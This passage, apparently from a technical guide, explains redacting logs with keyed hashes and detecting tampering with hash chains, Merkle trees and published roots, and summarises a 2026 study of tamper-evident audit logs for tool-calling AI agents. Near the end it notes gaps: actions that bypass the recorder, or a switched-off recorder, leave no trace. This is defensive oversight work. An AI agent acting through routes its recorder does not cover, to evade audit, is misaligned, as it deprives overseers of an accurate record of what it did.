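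An ordinary hash isn't enough for short values. Someone who knows that refund numbers run from R-0000 to R-9999 can hash all 10,000 and see which code matches. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, so that only someone with the key can test guesses:

```python
import hashlib, hmac

def pseudonym(kind, value, key):
    message = f"{kind}:{value}".encode()
    code = hmac.new(key, message, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()
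    return f"{kind}-{code[:16]}"
```

Using one key for the whole case turns R-7731 into the same code in the HAR file, the audit log, the webhook and the email, so a reader can still link them. The function keeps 16 hexadecimal digits, so among a million different values, the chance that any two share a code is about 1 in 37 million.

Not every value needs the same treatment:

| Value | Treatment | Reason |
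|---|---|---|
| Password, card number, one-time code | Remove | No join needs it |
| Session cookie or access token | Keyed hash | Shows which requests belong to one session |
| Refund number, customer name, account number | Keyed hash | Join key |
| Method, path, status, time, amount | Keep, after removing identifiers from the path | Needed to understand the event |
| Any other field | Remove | May contain a secret that nobody expected |

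The last row matters because a list of fields to delete goes out of date when the site adds a field, while a list of fields to keep leaves out new fields by default.

The program must put values into one format before hashing them, since "Example Ltd" and "EXAMPLE LTD" would otherwise get different codes. The operator should store the key apart from the redacted files and use a different one for each outside recipient, so that two recipients can't combine their copies. Someone with a bank statement may still be able to identify a customer from an exact time and amount. The operator should keep the original files encrypted, with few people able to open them, until the retention period ends.

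### Detecting changes with chained hashes

Hashes can also reveal whether anyone has altered the record. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. With shortened hashes, the refund might look like this:

```
1  click on "Approve"            previous 000000   hash 4be1a7
2  POST /refunds/approve, $240   previous 4be1a7   hash c90d35
3  response 202, R-7731          previous c90d35   hash 71f6e2
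```

If someone changes $240 to $24 in entry 2, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 3. The person could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so the operator has to regularly send the latest hash to a place the person can't alter, such as an auditor's mailbox.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for agents that call software tools. Each entry covers eight subjects, including the action the model proposed, any human approval, what the software ran and what changed. The system groups entries into batches, 100 at a time in the main tests. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 100, the operator needs to supply only seven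 other hashes.

The system then combines each batch's root, *M*ₜ, with the previous combined value:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

It publishes *R*ₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Each value depends on the one before, so a missing batch breaks the sequence.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often each version of the system detected it:

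| Change to the log | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the chain alone detected changes at nine of ten positions. It missed a change to the last entry because no later entry could expose it. The last row represents an operator who shows one history to a customer and another to an auditor. Each history is consistent on its own, so only a published value can reveal the difference.

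For each event, the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes. The researchers estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. Most operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be cheaper when both sides already trust the same one. A blockchain is more useful when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party.

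Event content can be redacted without breaking the chain because the chain contains only a hash of each event's full content. The content is stored elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events can receive the keys to those three and read no others. For browser recordings, the operator should hash each original file as soon as the recorder closes it, before anyone redacts a copy.

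A hash chain protects only what the recorder logged. An intruder who controls the machine can write false entries from then on, and they will pass the chain's checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that completeness is not a goal of their design. The chain cannot reveal an action that bypassed the recorder. For example, if the recorder never connected to the card form's frame, the chain would pass every check but contain no record of the payment.

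The researchers suggest running the recording software in protected hardware that can prove which version is running. That would make it harder for an operator to switch the recorder off unnoticed, but an unmodified recorder can still miss side effects that occur through a route it doesn't cover. To find such gaps, the operator has to cause side effects on purpose and compare the record with the service's own history of the account.
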